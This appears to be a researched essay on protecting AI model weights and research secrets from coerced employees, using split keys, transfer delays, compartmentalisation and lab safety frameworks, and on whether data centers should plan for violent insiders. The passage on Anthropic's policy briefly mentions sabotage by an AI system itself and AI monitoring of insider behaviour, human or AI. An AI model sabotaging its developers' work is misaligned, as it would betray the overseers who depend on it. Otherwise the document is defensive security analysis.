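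In this simple version, a person who holds the 10 and knows that the slope is a positive whole number can tell that the secret is below 10. Shamir prevented this by keeping only the remainder after dividing each share by a prime number. With the prime 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope now produces the first person's share, so that person alone has no information about which secret is right. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits. To require three people instead of two, the lab uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

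A coercer who controls only one person who holds a share therefore learns nothing about the key, even if that person complies. The lab can also lose one of the three shares and still recover the key. Giving shares to more people makes such losses less serious but gives a coercer more pairs to target, since three people form three pairs and ten people form 45.

The practical drawback is that people have to be available. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, protects the system's master key with a similar rule. Several volunteers from different countries travel to a secure site in the United States about four times a year, and at least three must take part. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a session by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept most volunteers at home, and some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff so the work could go ahead. This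 was sensible in the circumstances, but it gave one organization access that the rule normally splits up.

When the holders of a split key recombine their shares on a computer, whoever controls that computer gets the whole key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder use their share to do part of the calculation, so nobody ever has the complete key. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it from their third level upward.

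Model weights are harder to protect because a large model cannot in practice run while its weights are encrypted. The chips that train it or serve customers have to hold them unencrypted. A threshold scheme protects stored files and backups well, but engineers who maintain the running systems may be able to access the weights without any share of the key.

### Enforced delays

Bankers adopted delays 150 years ago because of coerced employees. In the early 1870s, American robbers were seizing cashiers at home at night and forcing them to open the vault. In 1873, James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, introduced a time lock that kept a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone who knew the combination. Robbers then had no reason to take a cashier to the bank at night, but they could still wait for the working day, as the Northern Bank robbers did.

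Limiting outgoing traffic suits model weights because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days. A gang that took a hostage to coerce an employee would have to hold the hostage and keep the employee working normally for all of that time.

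The limit also slows legitimate transfers, such as moving a new model to a cloud company's data center. The lab will need exceptions for these, and the exceptions will need their own approvals. A long delay gives the police more time to find a hostage, but a state that threatens an employee's relatives within its borders can wait it out. The delay also keeps a hostage in captivity longer, which is another reason to publicize it.

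Delays do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A two-page, 10-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through the same limit in less than a hundredth of a second.

### Whether more people means more warnings

Each additional person a coercer needs is another person who might raise the alarm. Suppose each coerced person independently has a 30 percent chance of alerting somebody. The chance of at least one warning is then 30 percent if the coercer needs one person, 51 percent if he needs two, and about 66 percent if he needs three, since the chance that all three stay silent is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

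The multiplication is valid only if the three people's choices are independent, which is doubtful when the same gang is threatening all of them. Suppose half of gangs are so careful and frightening that each victim has a 5 percent chance of raising the alarm, while each victim of the other half has a 55 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one of three victims raises the alarm is 14 percent against the first kind of gang and 91 percent against the second, or about 53 percent overall. The true figure may be lower still, because a gang able to threaten three families at once is more likely to be the careful kind.

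Victims may also make one another less likely to report. Someone who wants to report may keep quiet because a mistake could kill a colleague's child, or because they hope a colleague will take the risk. But a larger operation needs more guards, cars and hiding places, so outsiders are more likely to notice it.

Neither of the two bank officials in Belfast raised the alarm at work. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of doing so, both would stay silent 49 percent of the time, so the robbery can't show whether the chances are independent. A lab might reach the 66 percent figure if it picks people who work far apart and gives each a separate, safe way to call for help.

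### Where the pressure may move

Coercers may also target whoever administers these rules. If one administrator can edit the list of approvers or switch off a delay, threatening that person is more useful than threatening any engineer. A change to a rule should therefore need at least as many people as the actions it governs, take effect only after a delay, and trigger a notice to every approver. Someone must maintain these safeguards too, so some risk remains, but it falls on a few people whom the lab can give extra protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest compulsory vacations and job rotation for staff with high privileges, so that a colleague regularly takes over and may notice something wrong.

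Coercers can also threaten several people at once, as the Northern Bank gang did. The two-person rule then puts a second family in danger, which is another reason to choose approvers unpredictably and keep their names private.

Emergency access may be the most common weakness. A company that serves millions of customers will want one engineer to be able to fix a broken system at three in the morning without waking anyone. If that engineer can then do anything, the approval rule doesn't protect the lab during an emergency. A lab can limit emergency access to restarting and repairing services, and never allow it to be used for copying weights elsewhere. The access should also expire automatically and alert the security team whenever someone uses it. These limits will sometimes make an outage longer.

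### What researchers remember

These measures all protect files, keys or machines, but they can't make a researcher unable to describe a training method. Schelling's advantage of being unable to comply with a threat is therefore available for weights, though mostly not for algorithmic secrets. RAND's earlier study recommended keeping weights only on servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be infeasible to isolate research ideas completely, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and memory.

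A lab can still limit how much each person learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. Another team has found a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and Dr. Chen needs to know how it depends on the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security levels correspond to the same five types of attacker as RAND's levels for model weights.

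| Level | How the lab divides its research | What Dr. Chen could reveal about the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any employee can open any team's files | All of it |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | A summary of how results vary with the data |
| 3 | Groups with code names and membership lists; software records what passes between them | An edited summary without the techniques |
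| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each group; two people approve each transfer | A similar summary, marked so that the lab can trace a leak |
| 5 | Separate buildings and staff | A similar summary, but not the names of people who know the recipe |

Most of the benefit for someone in Dr. Chen's position comes at level 2, which needs no new technology. A coercer who threatens her gets a summary instead of a recipe that, in the example, is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The marking at level 4 helps investigators, but it would not deter someone acting to save a relative. At level 5, she cannot direct a coercer to the people who know more.

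Dividing research among groups still leaves the members of each group exposed to coercion. It works best when an adversary needs many pieces, because the adversary then has to recruit or coerce someone in each group. If one short idea provides most of the advantage, a single member of the right group can reveal it. The risk may shrink with time, since some ideas lose their value in weeks as other labs discover them, but others may stay valuable for years.

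Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to add little burden and level 3 to cause noticeable friction. Level 4 adds mandatory approval for foreign travel, a ban on remote work outside approved locations, and searches when staff leave secure rooms. Level 5 ends remote work on the protected research and may require some staff to live on site. Living on site would make a researcher harder to kidnap but would not protect their parents in another country.

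The restriction most likely to damage research is the level 5 rule barring people in the most sensitive groups from working in others. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas about data, model design and training, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is particularly hard on these researchers. Their study does not measure the harm to research, and it relies on 20 experts, only one of whom was listed as having expertise in AI research. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were burdensome but necessary against strong adversaries. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden.

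Level 4 also requires staff with the most sensitive access to disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. Employees who fear for their jobs may disclose less than the rule requires, as they may under strict screening.

### What AI labs have promised

In May 2025 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. One part, the ASL-3 Security Standard, was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. But it covered only "basic insider risk", meaning the risk from employees with no access to systems that process weights. It excluded insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had such access or could request it, even temporarily.

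"Sophisticated" here described a person's access, not their skill. A junior engineer under threat would qualify if she could request a few hours of access, so the exclusion covered most of the employees that someone seeking model weights would choose to coerce.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning. The standard addressed models that might help people make mass-casualty weapons, and Anthropic thought the danger came from large numbers of users getting a model without safeguards. A widely usable jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft, and few employees could steal the weights. For models that could automate AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

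This is a reasonable argument about the risk of catastrophe, although a thief who published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards. It leaves out what happens to the threatened employee. Critics also objected to the timing, because Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before applying it to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

A later dispute concerned who counts as an insider. Cloud companies run Anthropic's models in their data centers, and some of their staff can physically reach the machines. One critic argued that "insider" meant only Anthropic's own people, so the company had still promised to withstand corporate spies at its cloud partners. A defender of the policy took the word to mean anyone with authorized access. The critic estimated that the narrow reading excluded 50 to 100 people and the broad one 2,000 to 3,000. The IAEA's definition supports the broad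 reading because it includes vendors and contractors, but the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees". The defender agreed to press for clearer wording.

These insiders were still subject to some controls, despite being left out of the standard. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections that month, it announced that two people had to authorize access to model weights and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. These measures would hinder a coerced engineer, though the company did not promise they would stop one.

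Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version, in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry.

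Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", human or AI. This may well catch a coerced employee who acts abruptly, though perhaps too late to prevent the act. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is stronger, saying that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. The controls should cover everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

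The July update also shows a drawback of dividing knowledge. Anthropic now guarantees access to its unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, partly because some of the information is so sensitive. This reduces the number of people who could leak it, but also the number who can find mistakes in the company's reasoning.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. The policy makes no similar promise to someone who reports a threat, and it does not mention coerced employees.

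The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with dangerous capabilities. Its listed controls include role-based and time-limited access, which would reduce what one employee could hand over. The framework does not discuss employees under threat.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't discuss coerced insiders. Its September 2025 version ties each dangerous capability to one of RAND's security levels, with SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and higher levels for those that could greatly accelerate AI research. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, so a lab could meet the SL2 recommendation without any protection designed for a coerced employee.

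## Whether to plan for violent insiders at data centers

Approval rules, split keys and slow transfers defend against someone misusing a computer. But a data center, a building that houses the computers for training and running AI models, also has staff whom a colleague could hurt and machines that an intruder could wreck. Nuclear plants in the United States must plan for insiders who use force. Whether data centers should too depends on what "violent insider" means, because people use the phrase for three different events.

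### Violent employees, coerced employees and assisted entry

A violent employee uses or threatens force against people on site, and counts as an active violent insider in the IAEA's scheme. A coerced employee, like the two Northern Bank officials, acts quietly at work because somebody is threatening violence elsewhere. In an assisted entry, an employee lets armed outsiders into the building, either willingly or under threat. The Securitas robbery in Tonbridge came close to an assisted entry, with the gang using hostages to get through the door.

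| Event | Who uses force on site | Usual IAEA category of the employee | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent employee | The employee | Active violent | Early reports of threats, ways out of the building, fast police response |
| Coerced employee | Nobody | Active non-violent | A duress signal, approval by someone at another site |
| Assisted entry | The outsiders | Active non-violent | Confirmation from another site before the door opens |

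The IAEA counts opening a door as non-violent help, so an employee who lets in six gunmen is a non-violent insider as long as the employee doesn't use force personally. A planner who decides that violent insiders are too unlikely to plan for still has to consider armed outsiders whom an employee lets in.

### What US rules require of nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants. Its design basis threat rule, 10 CFR 73.1, dates from 1979. The rule lists one set of adversaries for sabotage and another for theft of the material most useful for making bombs, and the NRC expects covered plants to defend against them "with high assurance".

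Each list in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope* mentions insiders twice. Operators must assume that a violent assault from outside could have "knowledgeable inside assistance". The insider might only supply information, or might also open entrances, disable alarms or join in the violence. A separate entry in each list reads, in full, "An internal threat". An older version of the rule, which the law website Chan Robles reproduces, described this threat as an insider, "including an employee (in any position)".

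The rule therefore explicitly covers assisted entry and employees who join an armed attack. A lone employee who attacks colleagues presumably counts as an internal threat, but the public text gives no details, and the NRC does not publish its more specific requirements. The rule describes what adversaries do but not why, and it does not mention coercion.

Nuclear security requirements also vary with the risk. The IAEA recommends a "graded approach", in which requirements depend on the current threat, how attractive the material is and what an attack could cause. In the eCFR, some American security requirements for newer reactors similarly depend on whether an attack could succeed. A data center operator borrowing from nuclear practice should therefore begin by assessing the consequences of an attack on its own site.

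### Koeberg and Doel

In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at the Koeberg nuclear power plant near Cape Town, planted four bombs there. He was acting for the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting South Africa's apartheid government. The reactors were not yet running, and nobody died. The Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero* puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars.

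Wilkinson had joined the workforce at Koeberg twice, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. A senior executive later said that managers had expected an ANC attack and had identified 16 December as the likely date. If so, they predicted the attack well but still did not notice that the attacker already worked there.

The sabotage at Doel, in Belgium, is more mysterious. On 5 August 2014 somebody opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine, which is in a non-nuclear part of the plant. The reactor shut down automatically, as World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reports, and released no radiation. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* gives an estimated repair cost of €30 million. The reactor stayed out of service until December, while Belgium was already short of electricity.

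Prosecutors concluded that the person must have been an employee or subcontractor of the plant's owner, because only someone with access to the technical area could have reached the valve. They published a portrait of a suspect, and dozens of people called with tips, according to Galindo in *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. The investigation still ended after seven years without identifying anyone.

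The motive is unknown too. A few months after the sabotage, André Vandoren, who then led Belgium's threat assessment agency, said that the act had taken long preparation and that investigators were concentrating on terrorism. A contractor who had worked at Doel 4 had gone to fight in Syria, but he left in 2012, so he could not have opened the valve himself. An angry employee or one acting under threat would also fit the known facts. Without waiting to learn the motive, Belgium's nuclear regulator imposed stricter security on every nuclear power plant in the country, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*.

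Koeberg and Doel are good reasons to plan for sabotage by insiders but weaker reasons to plan for violent insiders. Neither saboteur is known to have confronted anybody, so by the IAEA's definition the person at Doel was non-violent, and Wilkinson, at Koeberg, arguably was too. A planner could reasonably object that anyone who leaves bombs in a workplace is violent. Even so, armed guards trained to stop an employee with a gun would have made little difference, because both saboteurs succeeded by not attracting attention.

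### Attacks on data centers since 2020

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who had tried to get explosives from an undercover agent so he could blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. He hoped to knock out much of the internet. The investigation began after a member of the public reported his online posts. Pendley pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence. He was an outsider, and the public record of the case includes no helper at Amazon.

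Such cases were still unusual four years later. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), by the risk intelligence company RANE, found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on data centers and similar sites. That September, during much wider unrest in Nepal, demonstrators set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center (2025), an American security research group, points out that it was not an AI data center.

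The most destructive attacks came from a state at war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Ten days later, an American or Israeli strike hit an Iranian bank's data center. Planning for violent employees would not have stopped the drones. An insider could in principle help a military choose targets, but there is no public sign that one did.

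Other recent attacks had links to data centers. In June 2026, a man allegedly broke into a fenced electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, and caused an explosion and fire. He faces five felony charges, according to *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026). The substation supplies a data center, though this does not prove the data center was the target. In April, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

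Europe has a longer record of this kind of sabotage. The German group Vulkangruppe has attacked technology infrastructure at least 13 times since 2011, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). Its 2024 attack on a Tesla factory stopped production for several days.

None of these cases involved a known insider. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting AI infrastructure, cites industry surveys showing that insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. But a breach can be as minor as an employee entering a room without permission, so the surveys are not evidence of violence. The report also warns that data center operators don't have to report physical intrusions and rarely do. Quiet sabotage by insiders could well be missing from the public record, though an attack that injured people would be much harder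 to hide.

The closest recent insider case comes from another industry. In November 2026 federal prosecutors charged a trainee at an Illinois ethanol plant with emailing a bomb threat to his employer, and police found an explosive device at the plant. The authorities evacuated about 2,500 homes for nearly a day, and nobody was hurt (Backus, *FBI Arrests One in Illinois Ethanol Plant Bomb*). The trainee has pleaded not guilty, and the authorities have not given a motive.

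### Violence at work in official statistics

Employees sometimes attack their colleagues for reasons unrelated to what the employer owns. In 2013, a computer contractor with a valid pass shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard, a guarded military site, without trying to steal anything.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 458 homicides at work in 2023, when about 161 million people had jobs. Most people who kill at work are robbers or other outsiders. In its study of workplace violence from 1993 to 2009, the Bureau of Justice Statistics attributed about 21 percent of workplace homicides between 2005 and 2009 to "work associates", a group that includes customers as well as current and former colleagues.

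If that share still held in 2023, work associates killed about 96 people, or one for every 1.7 million workers. At a data center with 200 staff and an average risk, such a killing would happen about once every 8,000 years on average. At a company with 50 data centers of that size, it would happen about once every 170 years.

Less serious violence is far more common. A later federal report, *Indicators of Workplace Violence, 2019*, gives an average of eight non-fatal violent crimes a year per 1,000 workers from 2015 to 2019, including threats and attempted assaults. At that rate, a site with 200 staff would have one or two incidents a year. A data center should have fewer, because police officers and prison staff raise the average.

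These statistics are a fair guide to the risk from an angry colleague, but not to how often a foreign state or an extremist group will recruit an employee for an attack, because such attacks are too rare to affect the totals.

### How a data center differs from a nuclear plant

An American nuclear power plant must have at least ten armed responders available at all times, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years. Britain protects its nuclear sites with a dedicated armed police force. Data centers usually rely on private guards, many of them unarmed and employed by a contractor.

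The legal powers of these guards vary by state. In California, a private guard can make the same citizen's arrest as anyone else and needs a separate permit to carry a gun. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, registered armed guards from private security firms have more power and can arrest people for offenses committed in front of them at the site they protect. Neither state expects such guards to fight off a trained assault team, so a data center's plan for serious violence depends on how quickly the police can arrive.

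Nuclear operators in the US must check the background of everyone with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas, and monitor those people for worrying behavior. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, according to the American Security Project, although commercial cloud systems that host federal data are subject to physical security rules.

Electricians, cleaners and technicians from equipment makers come and go at most data centers. Many buildings also have several tenants, so an AI lab may share an entrance with companies it knows nothing about. The lab doesn't choose the landlord's staff or the other tenants' engineers and can't dismiss them, but they have legitimate access to the building, even if they can't open the lab's own rooms.

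Data centers have a great advantage over nuclear plants because their most valuable contents can be kept in two places. If a fire destroys the computers holding a model's weights, the lab can restore the weights from a backup, provided the backup is far enough away. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the March 2026 strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. A customer with copies in only those two zones would have lost access to both. Each extra copy is also one more thing to steal, so the lab should encrypt it and split the key.

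A damaged reactor threatens the public more than a damaged data center does. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A fire at a data center mainly endangers the people inside, but an outage could hurt people far away if a hospital or an emergency service depends on the site. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector and argues that a disruption could spread from one essential service to another. This risk is a good reason to protect data centers, and a stronger reason to make sure that no essential service depends on a single building.

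### Testing the case for planning

The case for planning for violent employees at a data center rests on four premises:

1. Force would gain the employee something that stealth would not.
2. Someone with access might use force.
3. The harm would be large.
4. Planning would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost.

All four have to be true for planning to be worthwhile, and the answers differ for theft, destruction and attacks on staff.

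Stealing weights could do enormous harm, but using force would help the thief very little. An employee who threatens a colleague draws attention to a theft that may take hours, and the security team can cut the connection as soon as it hears of the threat. RAND's experts gave armed break-ins a good chance of success only when a leading state made the operation a top priority. Force would mainly help an employee get around a two-person rule, by making a colleague in the same room approve a copy. A lab can easily prevent this by requiring approval from someone in another building. There is no public case of anyone using force to steal model weights, so the second premise is also weak.

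Destroying equipment takes less time than copying weights, but an employee can usually do it without hurting anybody. The saboteur at Doel did €30 million of damage by opening a valve. In 2018 a former Cisco engineer deleted 456 virtual machines behind the company's Webex meeting service and shut down more than 16,000 accounts, all without entering a building. Force would help a saboteur mainly if colleagues were about to intervene.

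The harm from destruction depends heavily on how long the site stays closed. Suppose a data center has 100,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each, and an attacker destroys 1 percent of them, causing $30 million of damage. If the whole site then closes for 30 days and each chip's work is worth $2 an hour, the closure costs another $144 million. With these invented numbers, the operator gains more from reopening quickly than from saving the last few machines. Dividing the site into sections that can run separately would also help after quiet sabotage, an outside attack or an electrical fire, so the operator doesn't need to expect violent insiders to justify the expense.

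Attacks on staff are different because an employee who wants to hurt a colleague needs force to do it. Such attacks do appear in workplace violence statistics, though killings are very rare at any one site. The harm is grave for the victims and their families but no greater than in a warehouse or a bank. Sensible precautions cost little. Managers can take threats seriously, remove an employee's access before the dismissal meeting ends, and make sure that people can get out of locked rooms quickly.

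The case for planning is therefore weak for theft, moderate for destruction and strong for attacks on staff, which have little to do with AI.

The first premise is more plausible for assisted entry. Armed outsiders with an employee's help can get past locks and guards that would otherwise delay them until the police arrived. The Tonbridge gang used such help to steal cash. At a data center, a state might use it to steal model weights, and an extremist group might use it only to do damage.

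### Three possible policies

Full inclusion would treat a data center like a nuclear plant, with a design basis threat that includes employees who use force on their own or as part of an armed attack. No organization appears to have proposed copying the nuclear rule in full. The American Security Project comes closest. It wants the government to designate AI data centers as their own critical infrastructure sector and set minimum standards for their physical security, though those standards could require much less than the nuclear rule does. Experts also told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the federal government should do more to recognize the potential effects of an attack on data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026).

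The best argument for planning fully for violent insiders is that a few data centers may soon be worth as much to an adversary as any nuclear plant, and that an operator can't build defenses quickly once an attack seems likely. Such a site would need armed responders on every shift, screening for everyone who enters alone, realistic exercises in which some of the attackers are employees, and a plan for a guard who turns violent.

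The guards would cost little compared with a site worth billions. Keeping ten posts filled around the clock takes about 49 people if each works 1,800 hours a year. At $120,000 a person, that comes to about $6 million a year.

The benefit is more doubtful. Suppose an attack by a violent employee would cost $1 billion and the guards would halve the damage. Counting only their value against violent employees, the guards would pay for themselves only if the chance of such an attack was above 1.2 percent a year. If 100 sites of this value had each faced that risk for five years, we would expect six attacks, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400. There is no public record of such an attack. The past may be a poor guide, since both the value of AI and the anger about it are growing. Armed guards would also help against outsiders, but they would bring dozens of people with guns into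 a building that may have had none.

Treating the problem as ordinary workplace safety is closer to what the law already requires. Since July 2024, most employers in California have had to keep a written plan for preventing workplace violence, train their staff and log violent incidents. Under this approach, a data center would need a way to report threats, a procedure for tense dismissals, and drills for escaping or hiding. Supporters can point to statistics suggesting that an angry colleague is a much more likely danger than an armed conspiracy. But a plan written for angry colleagues may not cover an engineer whose family is being held hostage, or a guard who is threatened into opening the gate for a stranger.

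For most sites, the evidence best supports a compromise in which the design basis threat would include coerced employees and assisted entry, while the workplace safety plan would deal with employees who turn violent on their own. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that studies extremist groups, supports a similarly restrained approach in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. It identifies employees as a possible threat because they know a site's weaknesses, but warns against exaggerating the danger or treating lawful opponents of data centers as extremists. It proposes that operators, utilities and local police start by sharing information.

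Under this compromise, staff at the entrance could admit an unscheduled visitor or vehicle only after someone at another site confirmed the visit. Both people would have a duress signal. With five unscheduled visits a day and ten minutes per check, the checks would take about 300 hours a year. The operator would also agree with the police on how to respond to a hostage threat, and staff would practice the response. Interior doors could lock against intruders but would always have to let people out.

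In a shared building, the landlord would need to run these checks for every tenant, because an intruder who gets in through one tenant is already inside the building the others rely on. A lab that can't get the landlord to agree should keep its most valuable weights somewhere else.
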